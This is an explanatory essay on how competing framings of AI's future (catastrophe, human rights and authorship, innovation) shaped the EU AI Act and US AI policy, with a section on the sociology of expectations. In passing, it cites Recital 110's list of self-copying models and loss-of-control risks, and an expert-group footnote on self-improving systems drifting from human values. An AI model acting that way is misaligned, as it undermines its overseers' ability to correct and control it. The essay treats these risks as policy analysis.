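# How competing visions of AI's future shaped regulation in the European Union and the United States

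## What are the three framings, and who makes AI rules in the EU and the US?

Governments in Europe and the United States began to publish plans for artificial intelligence (AI) in about 2016. Most issued only ethics guidelines and recommendations, as the legal scholar Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*. The European Union (EU) chose binding rules, and in 2024 it adopted the Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, a single regulation for all 27 member states. The act bans some uses of AI, sets conditions for others and imposes duties on the companies behind the most capable models. The United States has no equivalent law, and its AI rules come from presidents, federal agencies and individual states.

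Lawmakers in the EU and the US have heard three competing accounts of AI's future. Some speakers warn of catastrophe. Others ask whether AI will serve human dignity and rights. Still others see AI as a source of growth and power that overly cautious governments could waste. Each account is a framing, a way of describing an issue in which the speaker selects a problem, a cause and a remedy.

All three framings appear in the AI Act itself. An EU law opens with recitals, numbered paragraphs in which the legislators give their reasons, followed by articles that set out the binding rules. In the first sentence of *Recital 1* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the legislators promise to promote "human centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and "to support innovation".

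Recital 110 of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, covers the systemic risks of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Systemic risks are large-scale harms that the most capable of these models could cause. The recital lists help with chemical and biological weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a model might pursue something its makers never wanted and they might be unable to stop it. Lawmakers added this passage while negotiating the 2021 proposal. The recital also mixes framings, because its list moves from self-copying models straight to bias and discrimination, and then to disinformation and privacy.

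### The three framings

In the catastrophic-risk framing, advanced AI could cause mass harm or escape human control because its capabilities are growing faster than people's ability to steer it. The remedy is rules for the most capable models, in place before the harm occurs and preferably agreed between countries. The best-known statement of this view is a single sentence from May 2023 that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The signatories included the prize-winning computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), but no leader from Meta signed.

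Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, pointed out that the public paid little attention to pandemics before COVID-19. The strongest argument for this framing is that if an accident is irreversible, a regulator who waits for proof will get it too late. Hendrycks did not dismiss present harms, and the press release includes a call to address them. The center's one-sentence statement doesn't indicate which rules to write. Even so, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, quoted it in her 2023 State of the Union address, as Csernatoni (2024) recounts in *Charting the Geopolitics and European Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Csernatoni is wary of the framing and asks whom such stories serve.

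In the humanist framing, AI must serve human dignity, judgement and rights. This framing has two strands, which have different proponents.

One strand stresses human authorship, meaning that people remain the ones who act and answer for what they do. Its usual proponents are philosophers and national ethics councils, the standing bodies that advise states on science and technology. In March 2023 the German Ethics Council asked, "Will the use of AI increase or diminish human authorship and options for action?" Its *Humans and Machines* (2023) argues that action in the strict sense is purposive, intentional and controlled, and that machines cannot bear moral or legal responsibility because they have no intentions. When an office hands a decision to software, nobody may end up responsible. The paper attributes this problem to careless delegation and recommends that AI support human decisions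 without replacing them.

The other strand stresses present harms such as discrimination and surveillance. Its proponents, mostly digital-rights and civil-rights organisations, blame the companies and public authorities that deploy the systems. On 30 November 2021, the digital-rights network EDRi and 119 other organisations asked for an AI Act built on fundamental rights, according to EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021). They wrote that "AI systems exacerbate structural imbalances of power", as quoted in Amnesty International's *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights*. By July 2023 the number of organisations had reached 150. Their examples in Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights* were monitoring in public spaces, predictions of who will commit a crime, emotion recognition, and decisions about welfare and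 asylum.

For a while, American officials used the same language. In October 2022, the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2022) announced the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, whose five protections included "You should not face discrimination by algorithms."

An unbiased program that decided welfare claims on its own would resolve much of the present-harms complaint but still fail the authorship test. In practice, both strands often lead to the same demand for access to a human. The Blueprint included access to a person who can consider and remedy a problem. The German Ethics Council (2023) asked that public offices examine cases individually and let people object.

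Speakers who use the innovation framing see falling behind as the main danger. They blame excessive regulation and the fear that produces it, and they want light rules and heavy investment. Vice President JD Vance stated this position most sharply at the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025, when he said, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He said it would be won by building power plants and chip factories (The Washington Times, 2025). Free-market think tanks welcomed the speech. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised it as a rejection of precautionary European regulation.

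Investors and industry ministries also regularly use this framing, and its European version relies on investment figures. Csernatoni puts private AI investment in 2022 at $47.4 billion in the United States and $13.4 billion in China, while the EU's Horizon 2020 research programme spent €1.5 billion on AI over three years. These figures show an investment gap, but they are not evidence that regulation caused it. The best argument for this framing is that delaying or abandoning a medical tool causes losses nobody sees, because there is no identifiable victim. Even the White House, while warning about biased algorithms, credited automated systems with earlier cancer detection.

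### A comparison of three manifestos

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, divided the debate along similar lines. They looked for sociotechnical imaginaries, visions of a desirable future through technology that people hold collectively and build into institutions. They took one text from each of three camps. The existential risk text was *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established group that expects superintelligent AI to destroy humanity unless governments intervene. The accelerationist text was *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The text from critical AI scholarship was the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which works with marginalised communities.

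Oldenburg and Papyshev asked what future society each text describes, who gains and loses in it, what role science plays, and how much room people have to change course. MIRI's writers want a global "off switch". Andreessen holds that more technology can solve any material problem. DAIR's researchers want communities to be able to refuse a harmful system even if engineers could build it. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three camps treat the future as fixed unless their own remedy prevails. That seems right for MIRI and Andreessen but is a stretch for DAIR, since nearly every reformer believes that a harm will continue unless someone acts.

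Comparing one text per camp shows the assumptions in each text and where the camps disagree, above all over who should decide, but not how typical each text is. MIRI is at the extreme end of its camp, which also includes signers of the extinction statement who run the companies whose work MIRI wants to halt. A milder text would have made the camp look less fatalistic. The method also does not show how such ideas enter policymakers' thinking. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they do not know, and they suggest interviews to find out.

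Their critical-AI camp is also narrower than the humanist framing. DAIR's text is a guide to doing research with paid participants and shared authorship, written by people who doubt that some systems should exist. In 2023, by contrast, the 150 organisations wanted amendments to a bill. The camp leaves out the human-authorship strand, whose clearest advocate, the German Ethics Council, welcomes AI wherever it expands what people can do.

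### How the EU makes a rule

An EU regulation starts with the European Commission, the EU's executive, which has a near-monopoly on proposing laws. The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Council, where ministers of the national governments sit, and the elected European Parliament then amend the draft separately. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022 and Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023, according to European Sources Online. Parliament's committees had voted a month earlier for bans on systems they considered intrusive and discriminatory, as Computer Weekly reported in *Civil society groups call on EU to put human rights*.

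Parliament, Council and Commission then settle the final text in a closed negotiation called the trilogue. They reached a deal on the AI Act on 9 December 2023. Parliament and Council approved it in the spring of 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August, with its obligations set to start in stages.

The legal force of a concern depends partly on where it appears in the law. Recitals "do not bind on their own", according to the legal guide *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles. Codifying a risk, meaning writing it into a rule that someone must follow, takes an article or an annex, and even an article may impose no duties. The European Commission's *Article 1* lists human-centric AI and innovation among the law's purposes but places no duty on companies. Recital 110 is not binding either, but it has influence because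 the European Commission refers to it when explaining systemic risk, and providers of models with systemic risk do have duties. They must evaluate their models, run adversarial tests, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025).

The Commission supplements the Act's articles with softer instruments. It issues guidelines, and providers of general-purpose models can use the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they comply. The Commission can also change parts of the law without new legislation. It may adapt the list of high-risk uses, which it must review every year, and the compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk (European Commission, 2025). Because of the yearly review, Oldenburg and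 Papyshev go too far when they read the Act as resting on a belief that correct labels today will manage risks permanently.

Any other change has to go through the full procedure again, as the Digital Omnibus did. Parliament and Council signed this amendment on 8 July 2026 (European Union, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It postponed the duties for high-risk systems and banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. It took effect on 27 July, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The ban began to apply on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, December 2026).

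Under the last sentence of recital 1 of the AI Act, EU member states may not restrict AI in ways the Act does not authorise. Americans are still fighting over whether individual states may impose their own restrictions.

### How the United States makes a rule

A president can act fastest by issuing an executive order, which instructs federal agencies. An order cannot create duties for private companies unless a statute already gives the president that power, and the next president can revoke it. President Joe Biden's October 2023 order used a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. President Donald Trump revoked the order on the first day of his new term.

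Agencies work from existing statutes, which Congress often passed long before anyone had AI in mind. To make a binding rule, an agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments and issues a final version, which opponents can challenge in court. An agency can also explain how an old law applies to a new tool, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did in 2022 when it confirmed that lenders must give applicants specific reasons for a refusal even when an opaque model makes the decision. Other efforts are voluntary, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework. Nelson, in *Regulating AI in the Evolving Transatlantic Landscape*, calls this reliance on existing law and voluntary commitments a traditional American restraint. Nelson led the work on the Blueprint, so this is an insider's account.

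Congress can make new law if both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it. The 50 states can pass their own AI laws without waiting for Congress, and several have. This has led to a dispute over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides a conflicting state one, so Congress could displace state AI laws with a single clause.

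In June 2026 two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft AI framework that would preempt state AI laws for three years. It would also write existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

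Whether the executive branch can displace state law by itself is a separate dispute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that no president or agency can, and it has contested every federal attempt since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Its position is well supported for presidents acting without a statute. It is less clear for agencies, because a regulation can override state law when Congress has given the agency that authority. The dispute there is whether any existing statute does so for AI.

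### Timeline of main decisions

- **12 October 2016:** White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*
- **25 April 2018:** European Commission's AI strategy
- **11 February 2019:** Trump's first executive order on AI
- **8 April 2019:** ethics guidelines from the Commission's expert group
- **21 April 2021:** Commission proposal for the AI Act
- **4 October 2022:** Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights
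- **6 December 2022:** Council position on the AI Act
- **14 June 2023:** Parliament position on the AI Act
- **30 October 2023:** Biden's executive order on AI
- **9 December 2023:** trilogue deal on the AI Act
- **17 May 2024:** Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination
- **1 August 2024:** AI Act in force
- **20 January 2025:** end of Biden's order
- **2 February 2025:** first AI Act bans apply
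- **10 July 2025:** Code of Practice
- **2 August 2025:** AI Act duties for general-purpose models apply
- **29 September 2025:** California law on frontier models
- **19 November 2025:** Commission proposal for the Digital Omnibus
- **11 December 2025:** Trump's executive order against state AI laws
- **4 June 2026:** Obernolte–Trahan draft on preemption
- **27 July 2026:** Digital Omnibus in force
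- **2 December 2026:** EU ban on "nudification" apps applies

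## How can an expectation about the future end up in a rule?

Lawmakers sometimes write claims from a speech about AI's future into law a few years later, even though nobody has to obey the speech itself. Sociologists noticed a similar process in industrial research long before the debates over AI regulation. In the sociology of expectations, an expectation is a statement about the future, and expectation dynamics is the process by which such statements, once enough people share them, attract resources, create obligations and change what people do.

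In *Promising technology*, van Lente (1993) argued that people turn promises into requirements. He based this on three cases: a research project at the chemical company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology, which filters liquids and gases, and the worldwide race to build high-definition television. The mechanism is easiest to see in the membrane case, where engineers at conferences wanted to know what Shell was planning and what Japan was funding because they feared being left behind. Each company that joined gave the others another reason to join.

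Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) wrote in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* that expectations "guide activities, provide structure and legitimation, attract interest and foster investment". They added that expectations can harden over time, making it difficult for people to leave a path they once chose.

### The promise-requirement cycle

*Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) describes a cycle that starts with a vague picture of a possible world. Supporters use the picture to win funding and a project of their own, and in return they have to specify what the technology will do. Repeating the cycle may or may not bring the promise and the work closer together. The usual example is Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a computer chip will keep doubling at a steady rate.

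Someone first has to state the expectation. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild, projected that the number of components on a chip would double every year. Shape of Code's *Moore's law was a socially constructed project* (2022) points out that the projection rested on four data points. Moore later revised it to a doubling every two years. A forecast at this stage carries almost no risk beyond embarrassing the forecaster if it is wrong.

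For an expectation to have influence, more than one person must believe it, according to Borup and Konrad. Chip designers, equipment makers and computer companies all needed to know how far the others would have advanced in a few years, and they all relied on Moore's curve to predict this. A firm could risk developing the next generation of chipmaking machines only if it thought chipmakers would be ready to buy them.

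Chip companies budgeted for the next expected doubling in the number of transistors on a chip. From 1988 the US government also helped to pay for Sematech, a research consortium of American chipmakers, largely because it feared Japanese competition.

In the 1990s the promise in Moore's forecast became a requirement for chipmakers. The industry published roadmaps that set out what each generation of chips had to achieve and by when, and a company that fell behind could expect to lose customers.

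At the end of a cycle, engineers either keep the promise or disappoint those who relied on it. MIT Technology Review's *Great Expectations* describes almost 40 years in which chipmakers kept their promise of doubling every 18 to 24 months, by far the most successful case of technical progress matching past promises. The doublings eventually slowed, and the industry stopped issuing its roadmap in 2016.

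*Expectations of artificial intelligence and the performativity of ethics* (Kerr, Barry and Kelleher, 2020) recounts how AI researchers found in the 1960s that their early methods did not scale to real problems, and how a critical British review in 1973 helped to cut funding. Hopes rose again with expert systems, which applied rules taken from human specialists. One of them, MYCIN, diagnosed blood infections with about 450 hand-written rules. These systems were expensive to build, and by the late 1980s many investors had given up on them. Borup and Konrad call this pattern a hype-disappointment cycle and note that expectations often rise again afterwards, sometimes almost unchanged.

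Lawmaking fits the cycle with two adjustments. One is that the duty usually falls on somebody other than the person who raised the expectation, whereas in the chip industry the people who made the promise also had to deliver it. For example, an advocate who warns about biased hiring software creates work for the company that sells it.

Borup and Konrad's cycle also needs adjusting for warnings, because it describes promises. They found that positive expectations outnumber negative ones in most fields. A warning can go through the same steps, from a speech to a shared worry to a funded institute to a legal duty, although its accuracy is harder to judge. Everyone can see when a promised chip arrives late, but when a catastrophe does not happen, supporters of the rule will credit the rule and opponents will conclude that there was never any danger.

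### Framing, agendas and imaginaries

Three better-known theories address related questions. The first is framing. In the standard account, from 1993, the communication scholar Robert Entman stressed that speakers make some aspects of reality more prominent than others. This helps explain why one official sees a biased hiring tool as discrimination and another sees it as a software defect. But a frame doesn't have to be about the future, and Entman's definition doesn't require that anyone act on it.

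John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) examines why a government takes up an issue after years of ignoring it. Kingdon argued that problems, proposals and political moods develop more or less separately, and that advocates have to join them during a short "policy window", which a disaster or an election may open. For AI, the obvious candidate is the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when EU lawmakers were already negotiating the AI Act. Kingdon's theory can explain why an old proposal suddenly succeeds, but it explains less about how a prediction becomes an obligation.

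Sociotechnical imaginaries are broader than expectations and change more slowly. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term in a 2009 comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) describes the imaginary as the collectively held vision and expectations as the specific claims that build and sustain it. The belief that a nation becomes great through invention, for example, is part of an imaginary. The consultancy Accenture produced an expectation when it modelled AI doubling economic growth by 2035.

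Barkett compared two essays from late 2024 by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and found that they share a rhetorical structure, which includes presenting advanced AI as inevitable. Barkett concedes that close reading cannot show whether an audience believed any of it. The same limit applies to nearly all research on AI and imaginaries.

### What four governments wrote about AI

*Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) is the fullest application of these ideas to governments. It draws on 14 documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, dated between July 2017 and June 2021. Governments had officially labelled each one an AI strategy, and each contained at least some policy measures. The documents vary in type and include a Chinese development plan, an American executive order, a Pentagon strategy, a French expert report and a speech by President Emmanuel Macron.

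Bareis and Katzenbach grouped the recurring themes in the documents without sorting them by country, then worked out how the themes fit together. All four governments told much the same story. They presented AI as inevitable, either as a break with history or as a continuation of a glorious past. In 2018 Trump announced that the United States was "on the verge of new technological revolutions". The governments also said that rivals were already moving, so their countries could not wait. Germany's high-tech strategy warned that in this phase "the fast beat the slow". Finally, they described the outcome as uncertain and argued that the nation therefore needed leadership.

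Bareis and Katzenbach find the story of AI as an unstoppable force inconsistent, because such a force would leave leaders nothing to decide. They suggest that the vagueness is useful because it gives politicians an opening to step in. The charge of inconsistency is a little ungenerous. A minister in 1900 could have thought that electricity was certain to spread and still have had plenty to decide about who got it and at what price.

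Germany, France, the United States and China differed over what AI was for. German officials concentrated on manufacturing and promised to protect self-determination. Macron's government put medicine and clean transport first, and Macron warned of an "Orwellian syndrome" in which technology becomes a means of control. The first Trump administration wanted to remove barriers for American industry. China's planners hoped that AI would sense public moods and give early warning of threats to social stability. In Bareis and Katzenbach's account, none of the four visions centres on AI escaping human control.

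Four of the five US documents in the study date from Trump's first term, and the Obama White House's October 2016 report on AI is missing, although the study was meant to cover strategies from 2016 onwards. Some of what it presents as American may therefore be specific to Republicans. The fifth document, from the Biden administration, repeats the theme of technological leadership, so at least that theme appeared under both parties.

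Bareis and Katzenbach then argue that the strategies help to bring about the futures they describe. Once a government funds laboratories and writes rules around a vision, companies and researchers organise their work around it, critics lose influence, and politicians stake their reputations on results. This "lock-in" argument is the promise-requirement cycle with a state in place of the chip industry. Oldenburg and Papyshev summarise it as though Bareis and Katzenbach had found such an effect, but the two wrote only that the process "might even lead to lock-in effects down the road" and that resistance or a change of government could interrupt it.

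The caution was sensible, since the 14 documents contain announcements and Bareis and Katzenbach did not track the spending or laws that followed. American presidents of both parties have since kept promising leadership in AI, while protective rules, such as Biden's order and the EU's high-risk duties, have proved easier to undo or postpone. One likely reason is that spending quickly gives people jobs and contracts to defend, whereas the people a future rule would protect may not know about it.

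### What if the expectation is right?

A sceptic could accept every step of the cycle and still object that governments backed AI because they had good evidence that it would matter. A health ministry that buys vaccines after epidemiologists forecast an outbreak also acts on an expectation, but one based on evidence rather than hype.

Bareis and Katzenbach conclude that recent advances in AI "are severely hyped" and criticize governments for adding to the hype, but they studied how officials argued and never tested what AI systems could do. AI has since advanced far beyond its state in 2021, and the leaders who called it disruptive now look better informed than their critics.

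Even Moore's law partly supports the sceptic. Shape of Code is right that so many independent companies could not have kept pace without coordinating, but the physics of small transistors also had to allow it. Aircraft makers could not have doubled the speed of aeroplanes every two years by agreeing on a roadmap.

Defenders of the theory reply that it concerns the effects of expectations, whether or not they are true. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, proposed that researchers study how people use the future in the present instead of trying to predict it. A sound forecast and a foolish one can both attract money. Bareis and Katzenbach themselves quote the political economist Vincent Mosco's remark that myths are "neither true nor false, but living or dead", which makes their verdict about hype even odder. The word "hype" also has a separate use in business. Consultancies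 sell models of hype cycles to help clients time their investments, as van Lente, Spitters and Peine point out in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, while innovation researchers study the effects of expectations.

The reply works as a defence of the theory, but some writers take it too far. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) argues that responses to an innovation, and even its eventual outcomes, depend less on the objective state of affairs than on how people interpret it. Interpretation matters, but AI researchers in the 1960s lost their funding when the programs failed, even though people had interpreted their work enthusiastically.

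Whether an expectation is true also matters when explaining why a particular rule exists, because good evidence, rather than advocacy, may explain the rule. Officials might have written the same rule after reading the accident reports, without hearing from any advocates. Lawmakers also have to judge whether an expectation is plausible, whereas a sociologist can suspend judgement. Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink (2011), in *Assessing Expectations*, warn ethicists not to assume that promises about new technology are plausible, and the advice applies equally to legislators.

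Political economists object, more cynically, that executives talk up the future because it raises their company's valuation and keeps regulators friendly. Barkett partly agrees but replies that such talk also gives executives a new role as stewards of humanity's future, and the interests that go with it. Two essays cannot settle the matter, but they do give a reason to check who was speaking and what they stood to gain.

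### Four tests of influence

A framing can precede a rule without having caused it. Four questions help to separate influence from coincidence:

1. Did the framing come first?
2. Did its wording carry over into the rule?
3. Did its advocates have access to the people who wrote the rule?
4. Would the rule have appeared without it?

A statement cannot have influenced a rule written before it. The extinction statement of May 2023, for example, cannot explain anything in the Council's text of December 2022. But the fact that a statement came first is only weak evidence of influence, because people had been voicing all three framings for years and almost any AI rule follows some speech that could have inspired it. Comparing successive drafts is more useful because it narrows down when a clause was added.

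Shared wording is much better evidence of borrowing when the phrase is unusual than when it is a word everybody uses, such as "trustworthy". Kerr and colleagues found that a 2014 report by the Irish policy agency Forfás, on the skills companies would need for big data, took its definition of "deep analytical talent" from a McKinsey study.

People may also borrow new language without changing what they do. Kerr and colleagues call this "generic" performativity, a term from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, and contrast it with "effective" performativity, in which practice changes. After reading 41 policy and industry documents and surveying the Irish public, they judged talk of "ethical AI" to be generic. Their article appeared in 2020, a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act, so the talk may have seemed empty only because it was too early to see its effects. To have that effect in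 a law, the wording has to appear in an article that places a duty on someone, not just in the recitals.

Meeting registers, expert-group membership lists and consultation files contain evidence of access to policymakers. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, Onur Bakiner analysed 302 responses to the draft AI Act and found that groups described the problems of AI in conflicting ways and often disagreed with lawmakers too. A submission therefore shows only that someone tried to influence the law. Famous people may not need a meeting to have influence. Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk appear widely in European, British and American policy documents on AI, although none of them became famous for work in the field.

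The hardest question is whether a rule would have been different without the advocates of a particular vision, because nobody can rerun a negotiation with one party missing. Analysts have to rely on the closest available comparison, such as a country where the same advocates failed or an older law that already contained the duty. For example, Congress has required lenders to explain refusals since the 1970s, so the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2022 statement on opaque lending models is weaker evidence of the humanist framing's influence than it may seem.

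## Why did the EU's 2021 proposal rest on fundamental rights and product safety?

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it combined two bodies of law that EU officials already knew well. From the Charter of Fundamental Rights, binding since 2009, it took the rights to protect, such as dignity, privacy and freedom from discrimination. From product-safety law, it took the method of requiring manufacturers to show that a product, such as a machine or a toy, meets EU requirements before they sell it. Five years earlier, the European Parliament had begun its work on AI with concerns about robots, liability and human survival.

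### Robots as persons

Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, wrote the first draft of a resolution on robots for Parliament's legal affairs committee. She began the draft, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2016), with Frankenstein's monster and the Golem of Prague. She warned that AI could overtake human intellect "within the space of a few decades" and that an unprepared humanity might lose control of its creation and, as a result, the capacity to "ensure the survival of the species".

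Parliament adopted the resolution on 16 February 2017 without those words. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) retains only "a possibility that in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity". Members also deleted Delvaux's forecast of "virtually unbounded prosperity" and her suggestion that governments seriously consider a basic income, and they added that lawmakers should act "without stifling innovation".

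Most of the rest concerned liability. Members worried that if a robot made its own decisions, an injured person might be unable to find anyone to sue. Parliament gave the Commission six options to study, including compulsory insurance, as for cars, and a compensation fund, with a registration number linking each robot to its fund. The last option was to give the most sophisticated robots, "in the long run", the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

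The last option got nearly all the attention. In March 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter asking the Commission to reject it, according to the RENFORCE Blog (2018), and 257 people had signed by June. Euronews (2018) reported that the signatories called the idea "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and said that Parliament's picture of robots relied too much on science fiction. They also accused Parliament of "a superficial understanding" of how unpredictable robots were, according to The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*. They objected on legal grounds that a robot with the status of a natural person would hold human rights, while one with the status of a company would still need human beings behind it.

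The letter was a little unfair, because Parliament had asked only for a study and had written that for the present "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". But the signatories had found a real weakness, since manufacturers have less reason to build safe robots if the robots themselves are legally liable for damage. Another of the six options would have weakened that incentive further by limiting the liability of manufacturers who paid into a fund. The Commission never proposed electronic personhood.

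The resolution's other paragraphs drew far less comment but look much more like the later AI Act. Members wanted an ethical framework based on the Charter. They warned against "fragmentation in the internal market", meaning different rules in each country, and asked the Commission to legislate under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws so that goods and services can move freely. One reply to Parliament's request already paired rights with product safety. According to The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*, the speaker wanted an ethical approach based on the treaty and the Charter, and pointed out that existing laws on machinery and general product safety already covered robots.

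### Ethics as a selling point

In October 2017 the heads of the EU's governments asked the Commission for a European approach to AI, and the Commission's first responses combined ethics with trade. In a notice of 9 March 2018, the European Commission (2018) invited applications for an expert group on AI, referred readers to a new statement by its advisory body, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, and promised a Digital Single Market with free movement of data.

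The ethics group had set out nine principles drawn from the EU treaties and the Charter, beginning with human dignity. Its members also warned that "regulatory patchworks may give rise to 'ethics shopping'", in which companies move AI work to places with lower standards. They therefore had a reason to want one set of rules, as did trade officials, who feared that differing rules would obstruct business.

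The Commission published its AI strategy on 25 April 2018. According to Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, the strategy aimed to increase Europe's industrial capacity and use of AI, prepare for social and economic change, and ensure a suitable ethical and legal framework. Officials compared AI to the steam engine and electricity and set a goal of more than €20 billion a year in combined investment. In the coordinated plan that followed in December, they wrote that leading on ethics "has the potential to become a competitive advantage".

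The focus on rights and safety reflected hopes for innovation as well as humanist values. Officials accepted that Europe might fall behind in AI, and proposed to compete on trustworthiness because Europe was unlikely to outspend its competitors.

### The red lines that disappeared

The Commission asked the High-Level Expert Group on AI to define trustworthy AI. Of the group's 52 members, 23 came from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society. Only four were philosophers, including Thomas Metzinger of the University of Mainz, who became the group's best-known critic.

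Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had to draw up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. According to Klöver and Fanta in *No red lines*, they held several workshops and then proposed to rule out autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition and AI systems that pretend to be human. Freshfields noted that the group wrote in a leaked early draft that such uses "should not happen on EU-territory".

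In the group's draft, published on 18 December 2018, the red lines had become "critical concerns". Members admitted in the text that they had not agreed how serious these were, and asked the public for its views. They still listed the same four uses. For example, they wrote that people must always know whether they are dealing with a human being or a machine.

The draft also had a section on "potential longer-term concerns", which the members described as "highly controversial". They named three: artificial consciousness, machines that make their own moral judgements, and general AI that improves itself without supervision. They thought the probability "may from today's perspective be very low" but the harm could be very high, and recommended research to reduce the uncertainty. In a footnote they explained that a self-improving system "might lose alignment with human values, even if its designers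 carefully implemented them", because nobody could guarantee that its goals would survive each round of improvement. Lawmakers put a similar concern about control into recital 110 of the final Act in 2024.

The group presented its final guidelines on 8 April 2019. According to the journalists Klöver and Fanta, the group had dropped the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" and wrote instead of tensions between principles that developers should weigh and document. The group cut the section on long-term risks to a short paragraph and noted in a footnote that some members took such risks seriously and many others found them unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta slightly overstate this cut when they write that the section "disappeared completely".

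Metzinger called the process ethics-washing. In slides for a panel at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) defined this as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation, and argued for binding, enforceable rules with democratic legitimacy. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he also dismissed "trustworthy AI" in a newspaper article as "conceptual nonsense", since only people can be trustworthy. But he called the guidelines the best in the world on their subject and praised their basis in European fundamental values. Olle Häggström shared his disappointment (Haggstrom, 2019, *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*), but he was not an independent observer, because he had worked with Metzinger on text that the group did not use.

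Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the group, told Klöver and Fanta that industry had too many seats. She also said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the technology lobby DIGITALEUROPE, had made sure that "red lines" were removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to them. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), she called the result a "breakthrough" and welcomed the group's diversity. Mariya Gabriel, the European commissioner for the digital economy, called the guidelines "a solid foundation based on EU values", according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Tech companies shaping the rules governing AI*. Neither statement addresses Pachl's claim about the red lines. The best reply is in the December draft, where the group wrote that its guidelines were not meant to replace or deter regulation.

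The charge of industry capture also fits the removal of the red lines better than the removal of the long-term section. By Metzinger's account, industry members removed the red lines. But the strongest resistance to the long-term section came from two academics. Klöver and Fanta report that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the section stayed. Many people who work on discrimination and accountability regard talk of conscious machines as a distraction, and they hold that view without persuasion from industry lobbyists.

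### From guidelines to a law

Proposals for regulation continued alongside the debate. In June 2019 the same expert group recommended governance based on risk and a review of existing EU laws, according to Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence*. The group also urged a ban on the mass scoring of individuals, which brought back one of the red lines within three months. A few weeks later Ursula von der Leyen, then a candidate for president of the Commission, promised legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI within her first 100 days in office.

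On 19 February 2020, the Commission published a White Paper, a discussion document that precedes a possible law. It proposed mandatory requirements only for high-risk AI, and would have counted a system as high-risk if both its sector, such as health care or transport, and its particular use were risky. Metzinger and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, a fellow member of the expert group, called the paper "too vague" in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* and complained that the Commission had not listened to its own experts.

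In the proposal of 21 April 2021 the Commission dropped the two-part test and sorted AI systems by intended purpose into four levels:

- **Prohibited:** systems that cause harm by manipulating people subliminally or exploiting vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities, and live biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions.
- **High-risk:** AI used as a safety component in products that EU safety law already covered, such as machinery and medical devices, and stand-alone systems in listed areas such as recruitment, credit, welfare, policing and migration.
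- **Transparency:** chatbots, emotion recognition and deepfakes, where people must learn that they are dealing with a machine or with artificial content.
- **Minimal:** everything else, with no new duties and an invitation to adopt voluntary codes.

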